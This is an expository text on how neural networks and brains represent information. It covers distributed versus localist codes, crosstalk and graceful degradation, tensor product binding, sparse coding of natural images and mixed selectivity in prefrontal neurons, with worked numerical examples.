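The zeros are weights where the two pairs' contributions cancel. For example, pair A contributed 0.25 to the second weight in the top row, and pair B contributed −0.25. When A's input appears, the first output unit receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second receives −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which is A's output.

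B does not interfere because its input pattern has a similarity of 0 to A's. The similarity of two patterns is the sum of their unit-by-unit products, divided by the number of units. It is 1 for identical patterns, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for orthogonal, or uncorrelated, ones. *Learning in PDP Models*, a chapter from a handbook on connectionist ("parallel distributed processing") models, shows that a test pattern retrieves a stored output in proportion to the similarity between the test pattern and that output's own input. When the weights store several pairs, the network's output is the sum of all the stored outputs, each multiplied by its similarity value. A's input therefore retrieves nothing of B.

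Now change B's input to (1, 1, 1, −1), which has a similarity of 0.5 to A's. Recalling A produces A's output plus half of B's:

(1, −1) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, −0.5).

The unwanted half is crosstalk. The signs are still right, so a threshold at zero would recover A's output, but crosstalk from many stored pairs can add up to more than the signal. Repeated error correction during learning can remove the crosstalk. In this example, the weights (1/3, 1/3, 0, −1/3) and (0, 0, 1, 0) recall both pairs exactly. Such weights exist for any choice of outputs as long as no input pattern is a weighted sum of the others, so a network with four input units can store at most four arbitrary pairs exactly.

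The network also works with partial cues. If the fourth input unit is inactive when A appears, the original weights produce (0.5, −1), which again has the right signs. Hinton and colleagues compare this with the way people can think of someone from a partial description, such as an intelligent actor who is also a politician. In their view, such a network reconstructs a memory from the cue and the weights, so there is no sharp line between remembering and plausible guessing. They took this as a point in favour of distributed memory because people's memories don't seem to separate the two sharply either.

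The capacity of an associative memory also depends on how many units are active in each pattern. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, discuss networks in which sparse patterns increase the number of memories the network can store.

### A network that maps words to meanings

Shared weights seem least suitable when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as when a network maps spelling to meaning. "Cat" and "cab" look alike but have unrelated meanings. Using one unit for each word solves the problem easily. Hinton and colleagues chose this task because a distributed network that could manage it should do even better on tasks with regularities to exploit.

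Their design has three layers. Units in the first layer stand for a letter or letter group at a particular position, and units in the last stand for elements of meaning, which they call sememes. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of words, such as those with a certain beginning, and sends input to every sememe that belongs to any word in the set. A sememe becomes active only if all the active middle units support it. The right sememes always meet this condition, but a wrong one can meet it too.

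Let p be the proportion of words whose meaning includes a given sememe, w the number of words in each set, and u the number of word-set units that are active for one word. An active unit fails to support a wrong sememe only if the other w−1 words in its set all lack it, which has probability (1−p)^(w−1). The probability that all u units support the wrong sememe is therefore

(1 − (1−p)^(w−1))^u.

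Suppose a middle layer of 1,000 word-set units serves 4,000 words, with ten units active per word and 40 words per unit. This is a quarter of the units that a layer with one unit per word would need. If each sememe belongs to 1% of words, any given wrong sememe comes on about once in 78,000 cases, so with 1,000 sememes about one word in 80 would have an error. But if each sememe belonged to 10% of words, any given wrong one would come on 85% of the time. The saving in units therefore depends on each word's meaning using a small fraction of the sememes.

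Hinton and colleagues also trained a small version with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units. It learned 20 three-letter strings, each with a random meaning in which every sememe had a 20% chance of being active. Connections among the sememe units helped correct small errors. The network had as many word-set units as words, so it saved no units over a localist one and is interesting instead for how it behaved when damaged.

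After long training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing a single word-set unit typically made several words slightly less reliable without eliminating any of them, which connectionists call graceful degradation. The network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests with one unit missing. In a localist network with one unit per word, the same damage would eliminate one word in 20 and leave the rest intact.

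In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word, because the connections among the sememes had pulled a slightly wrong pattern into a familiar one. Hinton and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, in which a person may read "peach" aloud as "apricot". The comparison is suggestive, but a network with 20 random meanings can't show whether people make such errors for the same reason.

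LibreTexts describes a study in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 intermediate units did, and then removed the units one at a time. It reports that the more local a unit's role was, the more severe and specific the resulting deficit. Ordinary training can therefore produce some units whose loss matters a great deal, so a connectionist network will not necessarily degrade gracefully.

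### Recovery of words that were not retrained

Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection of the word-set units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting figure was slightly lower because they made the network respond faster.) The network then relearned much faster than it had originally learned when it was at the same accuracy. When they left a few words out of the retraining, the network improved substantially on those words too, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* reproduces this effect after setting half the weights to zero instead of adding noise. Retraining on 18 of the 20 words partly restores the other two.

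The two-weight network that illustrated catastrophic interference can also show how this happens. Its correct weights are 0 and 1, which give 1 for the pattern (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0). Suppose noise changes them to 0.4 and 1.4. The output for (1, 1) is now 1.8, an error of 0.8. Retraining on (1, 0) alone brings the first weight back to 0, which lowers the output for (1, 1) to 1.4 and halves its error without any practice on that pattern. Retraining can also do harm. If the noise had changed the weights to −0.4 and 1.4, the output for (1, 1) would still have been 1, and correcting the first weight would have raised it to 1.4. With random noise, retraining on (1, 0) improves the output for (1, 1) about 65% of the time in this network.

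Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that in linear networks with at least as many weights as associations, relearning some associations is more likely than not to reduce the error on the rest. The probability approaches 1 as the network grows, if the numbers of retrained and untrained associations grow in proportion. The improvement is smaller when the network has more spare weights. If a network with 100 weights relearns 90 of 100 associations, the error on the other ten falls by 90% on average. With 1,000 weights, it falls by only 9%.

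Hinton and colleagues call this recovery a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations, because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it. The evidence from people is mixed. Stone and colleagues taught participants the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard, and after a period of forgetting, relearning some positions brought back others. But Stone and Jupp acknowledge that not every study has found recovery. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* adds that the benefit to untreated words varies considerably with the location of the damage, so a patient's lack of recovery is weak evidence against a distributed code.

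### Generalisation and new concepts

When people learn that chimpanzees like onions, they become more inclined to think that gorillas like them too. Hinton and colleagues explain this by representing the two animals with overlapping patterns.

Suppose each kind of ape activates four units, two shared by all apes and two of its own, and that all weights to an output unit for "likes onions" start at zero. Training the output to be 1 for chimpanzees gives each of the four active weights a value of 0.25. The output for gorillas, which share two of those units, is then 0.5. If the network next learns that the output should be 0 for gibbons and orangutans, and training continues on all three facts, the output for gorillas falls to 0.25. If it instead learns that the output should be 1 for gibbons and orangutans, the output for gorillas rises to 0.75. The network thus generalizes more strongly to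 gorillas when other apes also like onions, although it has no explicit rule for deciding how far the taste is peculiar to chimpanzees or common to apes.

This works only if the patterns already reflect the relevant similarities, and Hinton and colleagues admit that choosing good patterns is difficult. With random patterns, whatever transferred from chimpanzees to gorillas would be crosstalk. Generalisation and crosstalk both come from overlap between patterns, and they differ in whether the similarity is useful for the task.

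Localist networks have particular difficulty adding concepts, because each new one needs a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a given set is about one in a million. Localists can link units through intermediate ones instead, but each link then uses up several units. A distributed network needs no spare unit, because it represents a new concept as a new pattern over existing units. It can also split one concept gradually into two through weight changes, whereas a localist network needs a new unit at some point.

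### Adding bindings together

Adding the patterns for "dog" and "man" does not show which one bit the other, so Hinton and colleagues proposed combining each item with its role before adding the results. Smolensky's (1990) *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* turned this proposal into a general method, partly in response to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that connectionist models could not represent structure adequately.

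Smolensky gives every item and every role its own pattern of activity. To bind an item to a role, the network multiplies each activity in the item's pattern by each activity in the role's pattern, and a separate binding unit holds each product. To represent a whole structure, each binding unit adds up its products from all the bindings.

For example, let "dog" be (1, 1) and "man" be (1, −1), and let the role of biter be (1, 1) and the role of bitten be (1, −1). The four binding units have the values 1, 1, 1, 1 for the dog as biter and 1, −1, −1, 1 for the man as bitten, so "dog bites man" is their sum, 2, 0, 0, 2. The same calculation for "man bites dog" gives 2, 0, 0, −2. We can recover the biter from "dog bites man" by multiplying the binding units by the role pattern for the biter, adding the results for each item unit and dividing by two, which gives (1, 1), the pattern for "dog".

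The arithmetic is the same as in the linear associator, with the activities of the binding units in place of the weights, so crosstalk arises in the same way. If the role of bitten were (1, 0), it would overlap with the role of biter, and the same procedure would return the dog plus half of the man. A different readout pattern, (0, 1), removes the error. Smolensky proves that an exact readout exists whenever no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others.

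Beyond that point, the code gradually becomes less accurate. Smolensky calculated how many bindings fit before the expected crosstalk is as large as the correct answer, when the roles are random patterns over N units. His formula gives about 13 bindings for 100 role units and about 26 for 400, so capacity grows with the square root of N. The estimate is conservative because it adds the sizes of the errors, while in practice errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

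Localist codes are a special case of this method. In the interactive activation model, a unit for T in the first position is the product of one unit for the letter and one for the position. The same binding operation works for localist and distributed codes, so localists and their opponents disagree partly about which patterns to use for items and roles.

Tensor products still allow some confusions between structures. If a network adds "dog bites man" to "cat bites mouse", the total is the same as for "dog bites mouse" and "cat bites man". More specific roles, such as "biter of a man", can prevent this but make the representation more complicated. Hinton and colleagues had accepted a similar limit in their own scheme, and thought it might explain why people seem able to process only a few structures of the same kind at once.

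The number of units is a more practical problem. With 100 units for items and 100 for roles, the network needs 10,000 binding units. If the items are themselves structures with roles of their own, a second set of 100 role units raises the number to a million. Some of the models that Smolensky analyses leave out many of the binding units.

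## The case for a few active units at a time: efficient and sparse coding

Sparse coding, in which each input turns on only a few of many units, is a compromise between using one unit per item and using a pattern over many units. Its supporters mainly argue that natural images can each be described accurately with a few elements, and that a network trained to find such descriptions develops units that resemble cells in primary visual cortex.

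### Redundancy in what the senses receive

This argument grew out of efficient coding, the idea that sensory systems exploit regularities in their input. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, used a guessing game to show how strong these regularities are. He divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on the corner of a desk into 4,000 cells, each black, white or brown. People guessed the colour of each cell in turn until they were right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but six people made between 13 and 26. Attneave estimated that the picture contained at most 156 bits of information, compared with 6,340 for a picture with random colours, so at least 97.5% of it was redundant. People erred mainly at edges, especially where an edge changed direction. Attneave suggested that perception removes some of the redundancy and describes the input more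 economically.

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, applied this idea to nerve cells, eleven years before he published his dogmas. He proposed that sensory relays recode their input to use fewer impulses while losing little information. Common inputs would get outputs with few impulses, leaving the outputs with many impulses for rare inputs.

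Barlow illustrated this with a relay that has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose B rarely fires without A, and the four possible inputs have these probabilities:

| Input fibres that fire | Probability | Output fibres that fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0.90 | neither |
| A and B | 0.05 | X |
| A alone | 0.04 | Y |
| B alone | 0.01 | X and Y |

The input averages 0.15 impulses per time interval and the output averages 0.11, yet the output still determines the input exactly. Y now fires whenever A and B differ, which neither input fibre signals alone. Recoding to use fewer impulses can therefore produce units that represent relations in the input.

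Barlow also speculated that a single active cell might be enough to represent everything a person experiences at one moment, which would be the extreme case of a sparse code. He reasoned that with a million cells at the highest level, one impulse every tenth of a second could carry about 200 bits a second, while a skilled writer's words, at four a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, carry about 53. His later cardinal cells are a more moderate version of a sparse code.

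### Why removing correlations is not enough

Images are redundant, most obviously because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Principal components analysis (PCA) removes such correlations by describing each image as a weighted sum of patterns, with weights that are uncorrelated across images. The first few patterns account for as much of the variation as possible.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, applied PCA to small patches of natural scenes. Most of the resulting patterns did not resemble the stimuli that drive simple cells in primary visual cortex. These cells are selective for lines and edges and respond roughly linearly to light and dark. Each one responds only within a small region, whereas the PCA patterns spread over the whole patch.

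A small example shows what PCA misses. Suppose an input is a pair of numbers, equally often (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same inputs become (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The two numbers are uncorrelated in both codes and have the same variance, so no measure based on correlations between pairs can distinguish the first code, in which one unit is active at a time, from the second, in which both units are always active. Higher powers can distinguish them, since the average fourth power of each number is 0.5 in the first code and 0.25 in the second.

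The pairwise correlations in an image depend on how much of each spatial frequency (fineness of stripe) is present, but not on the phases, which determine where the stripes fall. Edges do depend on the phases, because an edge is a place where stripes of many frequencies line up. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) reports that PCA produces patterns that look the same when the images' phases are randomised, although such images look like cloudy noise. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) adds that an image remains recognisable if its phases are kept and the strengths of its frequencies are evened out.

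### Field's argument from natural scenes

How sparse a code is depends on the images it represents. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, showed this with two artificial images. One had scattered dots on 1% of its pixels, so a code with one unit per pixel needed only 1% of its units to be active. The other was the sum of ten striped gratings, so a code with one unit per grating needed only ten active units out of 65,536, while the pixel code needed a large share of its units.

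Field then analysed six photographs of natural scenes in England and Greece. He described the photographs with filters that each respond to stripes in a limited region, and varied the filters' bandwidth, the range of spatial frequencies each one responds to. He kept the total number of filters the same. He measured how much of the variation in an image the most active few percent of filters accounted for. This share was generally largest when the bandwidth was between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency. Simple cells typically have bandwidths of 1 to 2 octaves.

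Field's earlier analysis used only six photographs, which he acknowledged could not prove much, and it compared filters of only one family. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, extended the analysis to 55 scenes and measured sparseness by kurtosis. Kurtosis, which is calculated from the fourth power of deviations from the mean, is zero for a bell curve and high for a unit that is usually almost silent but occasionally responds strongly. Kurtosis was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in mammalian visual cortex.

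Field contrasted two ways of exploiting redundancy. A compact code, such as PCA that keeps only the first few patterns, uses fewer units. A "sparse distributed" code keeps the same number of units but has only a few respond to any one image, although all are equally likely to respond across the whole range of images. The redundancy remains in a simple form, since the best guess about any unit is that it is inactive.

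### How Olshausen and Field's algorithm works

Field designed his filters by hand. Olshausen and Field went on to develop an algorithm that learns them. It describes an image patch I as a weighted sum of small pictures called basis functions, written φ. The weight on each basis function is its coefficient, a, which corresponds to the activity of one unit. The algorithm minimises the cost

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ).

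The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over the pixels. The second is a sparseness penalty, weighted by the constant λ. The full version also divides each coefficient by a scaling constant. For S, Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²), and got similar results.

All three penalise activity more when it is spread over many units. With log(1 + a²), for example, the penalty is 0.69 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71), although both pairs have the same sum of squares.

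Learning alternates between an inner and an outer step. In the inner step, the basis functions stay fixed and the algorithm finds the best coefficients for one patch. Each coefficient changes in proportion to

bᵢ − Σ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/2) S′(aᵢ).

Here bᵢ is the dot product of the patch with the unit's basis function, which is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. Cᵢⱼ is the dot product of two basis functions, so the middle term inhibits a unit in proportion to the activity of units whose basis functions overlap with its own, including the unit itself. The last term, in which S′ is the slope of the penalty, pushes the coefficient towards zero.

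The outer step updates the basis functions after many patches. For each unit, the algorithm multiplies the residual (the part of each patch that the reconstruction missed) by the unit's coefficient, averages the results over the patches, and adds a small fraction of that average to the unit's basis function. The basis functions of active units therefore take on some of what the network failed to reconstruct. The algorithm also adjusts the size of each basis function to keep the variances of the coefficients equal. Otherwise, it could reduce the penalty by making the basis functions larger and the coefficients smaller.

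Olshausen and Field point out that a network could do all this with local operations. The network would need feedback, however, because the missing part of the patch depends on every active unit. Some cells would have to compute it and make it available where the connections change.

### Competition between three directions

The algorithm also works with an overcomplete set of basis functions, which has more members than the input has dimensions. An input then has many exact descriptions, and the penalty determines which one the network uses.

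Take an input of two numbers and three units, whose basis functions are the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the input be (0.6, 0.8), exactly the third direction. It is also 0.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the second. The table compares three ways of setting the coefficients:

| Direction | Plain dot product | Exact, smallest sum of squares | Penalty on absolute values, λ = 0.2 |
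| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Plain dot products activate all three units because all three directions overlap with the input. Used as coefficients, they reconstruct (1.2, 1.6), twice the input, because the units also overlap with each other and parts of the input are counted more than once. Minimizing the sum of squared coefficients gives an exact reconstruction but spreads the activity over all three units. The sparse solution uses only the third unit, with a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 1 because the penalty shrinks it slightly.

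The inner step reaches this solution through competition between units. Suppose all coefficients start at zero, none may become negative, and each update adds half the value of the expression for the inner step. After one update, the coefficients are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. The first two units together inhibit the third, and the third inhibits each of them. But the third accounts for the whole input with a lower total penalty, so its coefficient slowly rises while the others fall. By the fiftieth update, the first two coefficients are zero and the third is 0.9.

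More than one unit can stay active. For the input (0.3, 0.9), the dot products are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The second and third units each settle at about 0.44, and the first is silent.

Competition also makes a unit's response depend on how well the other units fit the input. The second unit has a dot product of 0.8 with both inputs, (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.8). It is silent for the first but settles at 0.7 for the second, which no other unit fits better. Olshausen and Field (1997) suggest in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that this effect might explain why real simple cells respond slightly nonlinearly.

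### The filters that emerged

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images made from a few known elements, including overlapping ones, and it recovered the elements. They then trained 192 basis functions, starting from random values, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Before training, they filtered the photographs to even out the strengths of most spatial frequencies and reduce the highest ones. The basis functions stabilised after about 400,000 patches.

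Almost all of the basis functions became localised, oriented stripes or edges of various widths. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2 for simple cells. With a reconstruction error of 10% of the images' variance, the coefficients had an average kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 for the random basis functions.

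Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters by aiming for statistical independence, meaning that one unit's output gives no information about another's. Their method, independent components analysis (ICA), produced 144 filters from 17,595 patches of trees, leaves and similar scenery. Most of the filters were localised and oriented. The ICA filters' outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.0, compared with 3.7 for PCA on the same images.

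The agreement between the two methods is less striking because Bell and Sejnowski's version of ICA in effect assumes that the independent outputs have sparse distributions. The methods differ more in their constraints. The ICA filters cannot be overcomplete, and each has a definite output that doesn't depend on competition, while Olshausen and Field's coefficients need not be independent or even uncorrelated. Most of the ICA filters also responded to fine detail, whereas cells in the cortex cover a range of several octaves. This was partly due to preprocessing, since ICA produced basis functions at several scales when Bell and Sejnowski ran it on Olshausen's images.

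These results show that a preference for sparse descriptions is enough to produce filters like those of simple cells, but not that the cortex develops its filters for that reason. There is also evidence against Barlow's original reason, reducing redundancy. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) found that the oriented filters produced by ICA reduced redundancy only about 3% more than randomly chosen filters with uncorrelated outputs. ICA also did worse than PCA at reconstructing images accurately from a limited number of bits. They also note that primary visual cortex has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, so it has no obvious need to compress its input. If oriented cells are useful, it is probably mostly for reasons other than reducing redundancy.

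### The cost of spikes

*Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) lists several other possible benefits of sparse codes, including lower energy use and greater memory capacity.

The energy argument can use a formula from Barlow's 1961 paper. Suppose each of F fibres fires with probability p in a short time interval, independently of the others and without noise. Together they can carry at most

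−F × [p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits per interval.

Like the on-off units in coarse coding, a fibre carries the most information when it fires half the time. But the information per spike rises as p falls, because a rare spike is more informative than a common one. A population can therefore carry the same message with fewer spikes if it has more cells. For a message of 100 bits per interval:

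| Cells | Share active | Spikes | Cost including upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 51 |
| 200 | 11% | 22 | 24 |
| 500 | 3.1% | 16 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 13 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 9 | 109 |

The last column shows the energy each code uses if keeping a cell alive for one interval takes a hundredth as much energy as a spike, a ratio chosen for illustration. The code with 500 cells then uses the least energy in the table, and the very sparse code with 10,000 cells uses more than the dense one. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* likewise describes efficient coding as a trade-off between the energy of the responses and the number of neurons. The energy argument therefore favours a sparse code over a dense one, but not the sparsest code possible.

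### Memory capacity

Sparse patterns can also reduce crosstalk between memories. Imagine a network with 1,000 input units and 1,000 output units, in which each connection is on or off. The network stores a pair of patterns by turning on every connection between an active input unit and an active output unit. It recalls an output pattern by activating each output unit that has an "on" connection from every active input unit.

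This rule always recovers the right output units, but it adds wrong ones when too many connections are on. If each pattern has k active units, a new pair uses k² connections, so dense patterns fill the network quickly. With random patterns, and an average of no more than one wrong unit per recall, the network can store approximately:

- 9 pairs with 500 active units in each pattern
- 210 pairs with 100 active units
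- 6,600 pairs with 10 active units

A sparse pattern contains less information than a dense one. In a set of 1,000 units, a pattern with 10 active units contains about 78 bits, while one with 500 active units contains about 995. But the stored output patterns together contain about 510,000 bits in the sparsest case and about 9,000 in the densest.

The size of the advantage depends on the network. Rolls and Treves claim it only for some associative memories and examine how generally it holds. For example, a linear associator can store no more arbitrary pairs exactly than it has input units, however sparse the patterns are. Learned patterns are also rarely random, and any overlap between the patterns for similar items brings back some of the crosstalk.

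### Predictions about real neurons

Physiologists can test the theory with recordings. It predicts that during natural scenes, each cell in primary visual cortex should be nearly silent most of the time and occasionally respond strongly, and that only a small fraction of cells should be active at any moment. Field's version adds that cells should be active roughly equally often over many scenes. The predictions are specific to natural scenes because a few edges may not be enough to describe artificial stimuli such as random dots.

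Overcomplete coding also predicts that cells compete. A cell's response to part of a scene should fall when the surrounding scene makes a different cell with an overlapping filter a better match, even if the first cell's preferred stimulus is still present. A plain linear filter's response would not change.

In 1961, Barlow predicted that common stimuli should produce fewer impulses, that the code should change when the probabilities of stimuli change, and that cells may respond to features that have no simple physical description. The third prediction matters most for the later stages of vision, which the algorithm does not yet cover. Olshausen and Field left those stages as a challenge, along with some properties of simple cells, such as their preference for one direction of movement.

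The theory is much less specific about how sparse the cortex should be. In the algorithm, sparsity depends on λ and the number of basis functions, both of which Olshausen and Field chose. Finding that 2% or 10% of cells are active would therefore not settle whether the cortex uses such a code. Finding no competition between overlapping cells, however, would count against the overcomplete version.

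## The case for neurons that respond to combinations: mixed selectivity

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that animals need for flexible behaviour, have mixed selectivity, meaning that their firing depends on several independent variables. One such cell may fire to a picture only when the picture comes first in a sequence, and more strongly during one task than another. These cells are harder to label than the simple cells that sparse coding describes, which each have a fairly clear label, such as a line of a certain width and tilt.

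Mixed-selectivity neurons make it hard to say what each cell is for. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, recall that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge". Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) give a simple reason to expect neurons to serve several tasks. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of these neurons after two or three tasks.

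Fusi and his collaborators also make the stronger claim that mixing is useful in itself because it lets a very simple readout solve many different tasks.

### Linear and nonlinear mixing

Tye and colleagues use the example of a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of the two fruits. It should eat the fruit if the smells match, since the other mouse has evidently survived eating it. The two variables, breath and fruit, give four conditions. The table shows made-up firing rates, in spikes per second, for three neurons.

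| Neuron | Banana breath, finds banana | Banana breath, finds strawberry | Strawberry breath, finds banana | Strawberry breath, finds strawberry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The pure neuron's rate depends only on the fruit. For the linear mixed neuron, finding a strawberry adds 10 spikes and strawberry breath adds 5, and neither effect depends on the other. For the nonlinear neuron, the fruit makes no difference after banana breath but adds 15 spikes after strawberry breath, so no sum of separate effects can reproduce its rates.

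Experimenters test for mixed selectivity with regression. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, for example, predicts each neuron's firing rate from two variables separately, then compares this with a model that adds an interaction between them.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed or pure depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if the variables are written praise and spoken praise, but pure if the variable is the total amount of praise. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* raises the similar possibility that real prefrontal cells encode variables nobody has discovered yet.

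### The exclusive-or problem

Write the fruit as F and the breath as B, with 0 for banana and 1 for strawberry, and suppose that one pure neuron has activity F and another has activity B. A readout neuron compares a weighted sum of the two with a threshold. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to divide the four conditions into those where the readout fires and those where it stays silent. It can produce 14 of them:

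- firing always or never (2)
- firing in exactly one condition (4)
- firing in all conditions but one (4)
- following one variable or its opposite, and ignoring the other variable (4)

It cannot fire only when the fruit and breath match, which is what the mouse needs, or only when they differ, which logicians call exclusive-or. The reason is the same as for the vowels in ASCII. The matching patterns, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to (1, 1), and so do the non-matching patterns, (0, 1) and (1, 0).

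The mouse's problem becomes solvable if we add a nonlinear neuron with activity F × B, which is active only when both variables are 1. With weights of −1, −1 and 2, the scores are 0 for both matching conditions and −1 for both non-matching ones, so a threshold of −0.5 separates them. All 16 classifications are now possible, because the weight on F sets the score for (1, 0), the weight on B sets the score for (0, 1), and the weight on the new neuron can then set the score for (1, 1) without changing the others.

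A linear mixed neuron would not have helped. If its activity is (F + B)/2, putting a weight on it has the same effect as putting half that weight on each of the two pure neurons. Linear mixing can make every neuron in a population hard to label without changing what a readout can do. The same is true of artificial neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that rotating the feature directions is enough to make them polysemantic.

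Pure neurons fail on only two classifications in the mouse's case, but the failures quickly become the majority as the number of variables grows:

| Two-valued variables | Conditions | Possible classifications | Classifications a linear readout of pure neurons can produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 (41%) |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 (3%) |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 (0.002%) |

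However, most of these classifications are arbitrary, and an animal will never need them. The argument for mixed selectivity is strongest if the animal can't predict which classifications it will need.

### Dimensionality

Each activity pattern of a population is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The dimensionality of the population's activity is the smallest number of axes, in any direction, that can specify the positions of these points. The mouse's four conditions give four points. With pure and linear mixed neurons, the points lie on a flat plane, so the dimensionality is two however many such neurons there are. Adding the neuron with activity F × B moves one point off the plane, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron (a triangular pyramid) and the dimensionality rises to three. The readout's threshold corresponds to a flat sheet that cuts the space in two,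 and such a sheet can separate any set of a tetrahedron's corners from the rest.

Nonlinear mixing produces high dimensionality only if the neurons also differ from each other. A thousand copies of the F × B neuron add no more dimensions than a single copy does.

High dimensionality doesn't require a distributed code either. The F × B neuron responds to only one combination, and a population with one such cell for each condition has the highest dimensionality possible. Nonlinear mixed selectivity therefore includes an extreme localist code as a special case. High dimensionality is evidence against pure neurons, but it doesn't by itself rule out a code with one cell per combination.

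### Monkeys remembering two objects

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues looked for high dimensionality in recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one object and then, after a short delay, a different one. After a second delay, the experimenters tested its memory in one of two ways. In the recognition task, the monkey saw another sequence and had to release a bar if the sequence matched. In the recall task, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with two tasks there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

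Many neurons showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded when object C came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to A or D as the second object, but only in the recall task and only when C came first.

Rigotti and colleagues first asked whether such neurons carry information that ordinary tests of selectivity miss. They added noise to the data so that no neuron's average response differed between the two tasks, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. Those differences can still carry information about the task. For example, a neuron could fire to C during recognition and equally strongly to D during recall. Its average rate would be the same in both tasks, but its response would help identify the task when combined with that of a neuron that signals which object appeared. In the altered data, a decoder could identify the task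 only at chance level early in the trial, but its accuracy rose as the monkeys had more to remember. The same method worked for the identity of each object.

To estimate dimensionality, they used the link between dimensions and classifications. They trained a linear readout to give the same answer on all trials of a condition and tested it on trials left out of the training. With 24 conditions there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible yes-or-no classifications. The number that a readout can learn grows exponentially with the dimensionality, so they estimated that number and worked backwards. On their scale the maximum is 24, the number of conditions. (A tetrahedron would score 4 rather than 3, because the readout's threshold does the work of an extra axis.)

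To estimate what a larger population could do, they also made new neurons from the recorded ones by relabelling the objects. One cell's responses to A, B, C and D might become a new cell's responses to B, D, A and C. As the population grew, its dimensionality levelled off near the maximum of 24. With simulated pure neurons that had the same amount of noise, it stayed below 8, and the readout could learn far fewer classifications. A population of pure neurons should have about seven dimensions, three for the first object, three for the second and one for the task.

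The figure of 24 assumes that the cortex contains cells with all the relabelled preferences, although Rigotti and colleagues did check that relabelling did not create dimensions artificially. The measure is also a poor guide to how strong the nonlinear mixing is, because even a weak interaction can support a readout if there are enough neurons to average out the noise. The comparison with pure neurons is more robust, since adding more pure neurons would never raise the limit on their dimensionality.

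The recordings are also evidence against a code in which each combination has its own cell. Activity was fairly dense, and the neurons with the sparsest responses contributed little to the dimensionality.

### What happened when the monkeys made mistakes

If high dimensionality helps monkeys respond correctly, it should fall when they make errors. Rigotti and colleagues tested this in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task. They used the 121 neurons that had enough error trials. The maximum dimensionality was now 12, one dimension for each sequence of two objects. Dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Differences in the number of trials, the average firing rate or the variability of single neurons did not explain the drop.

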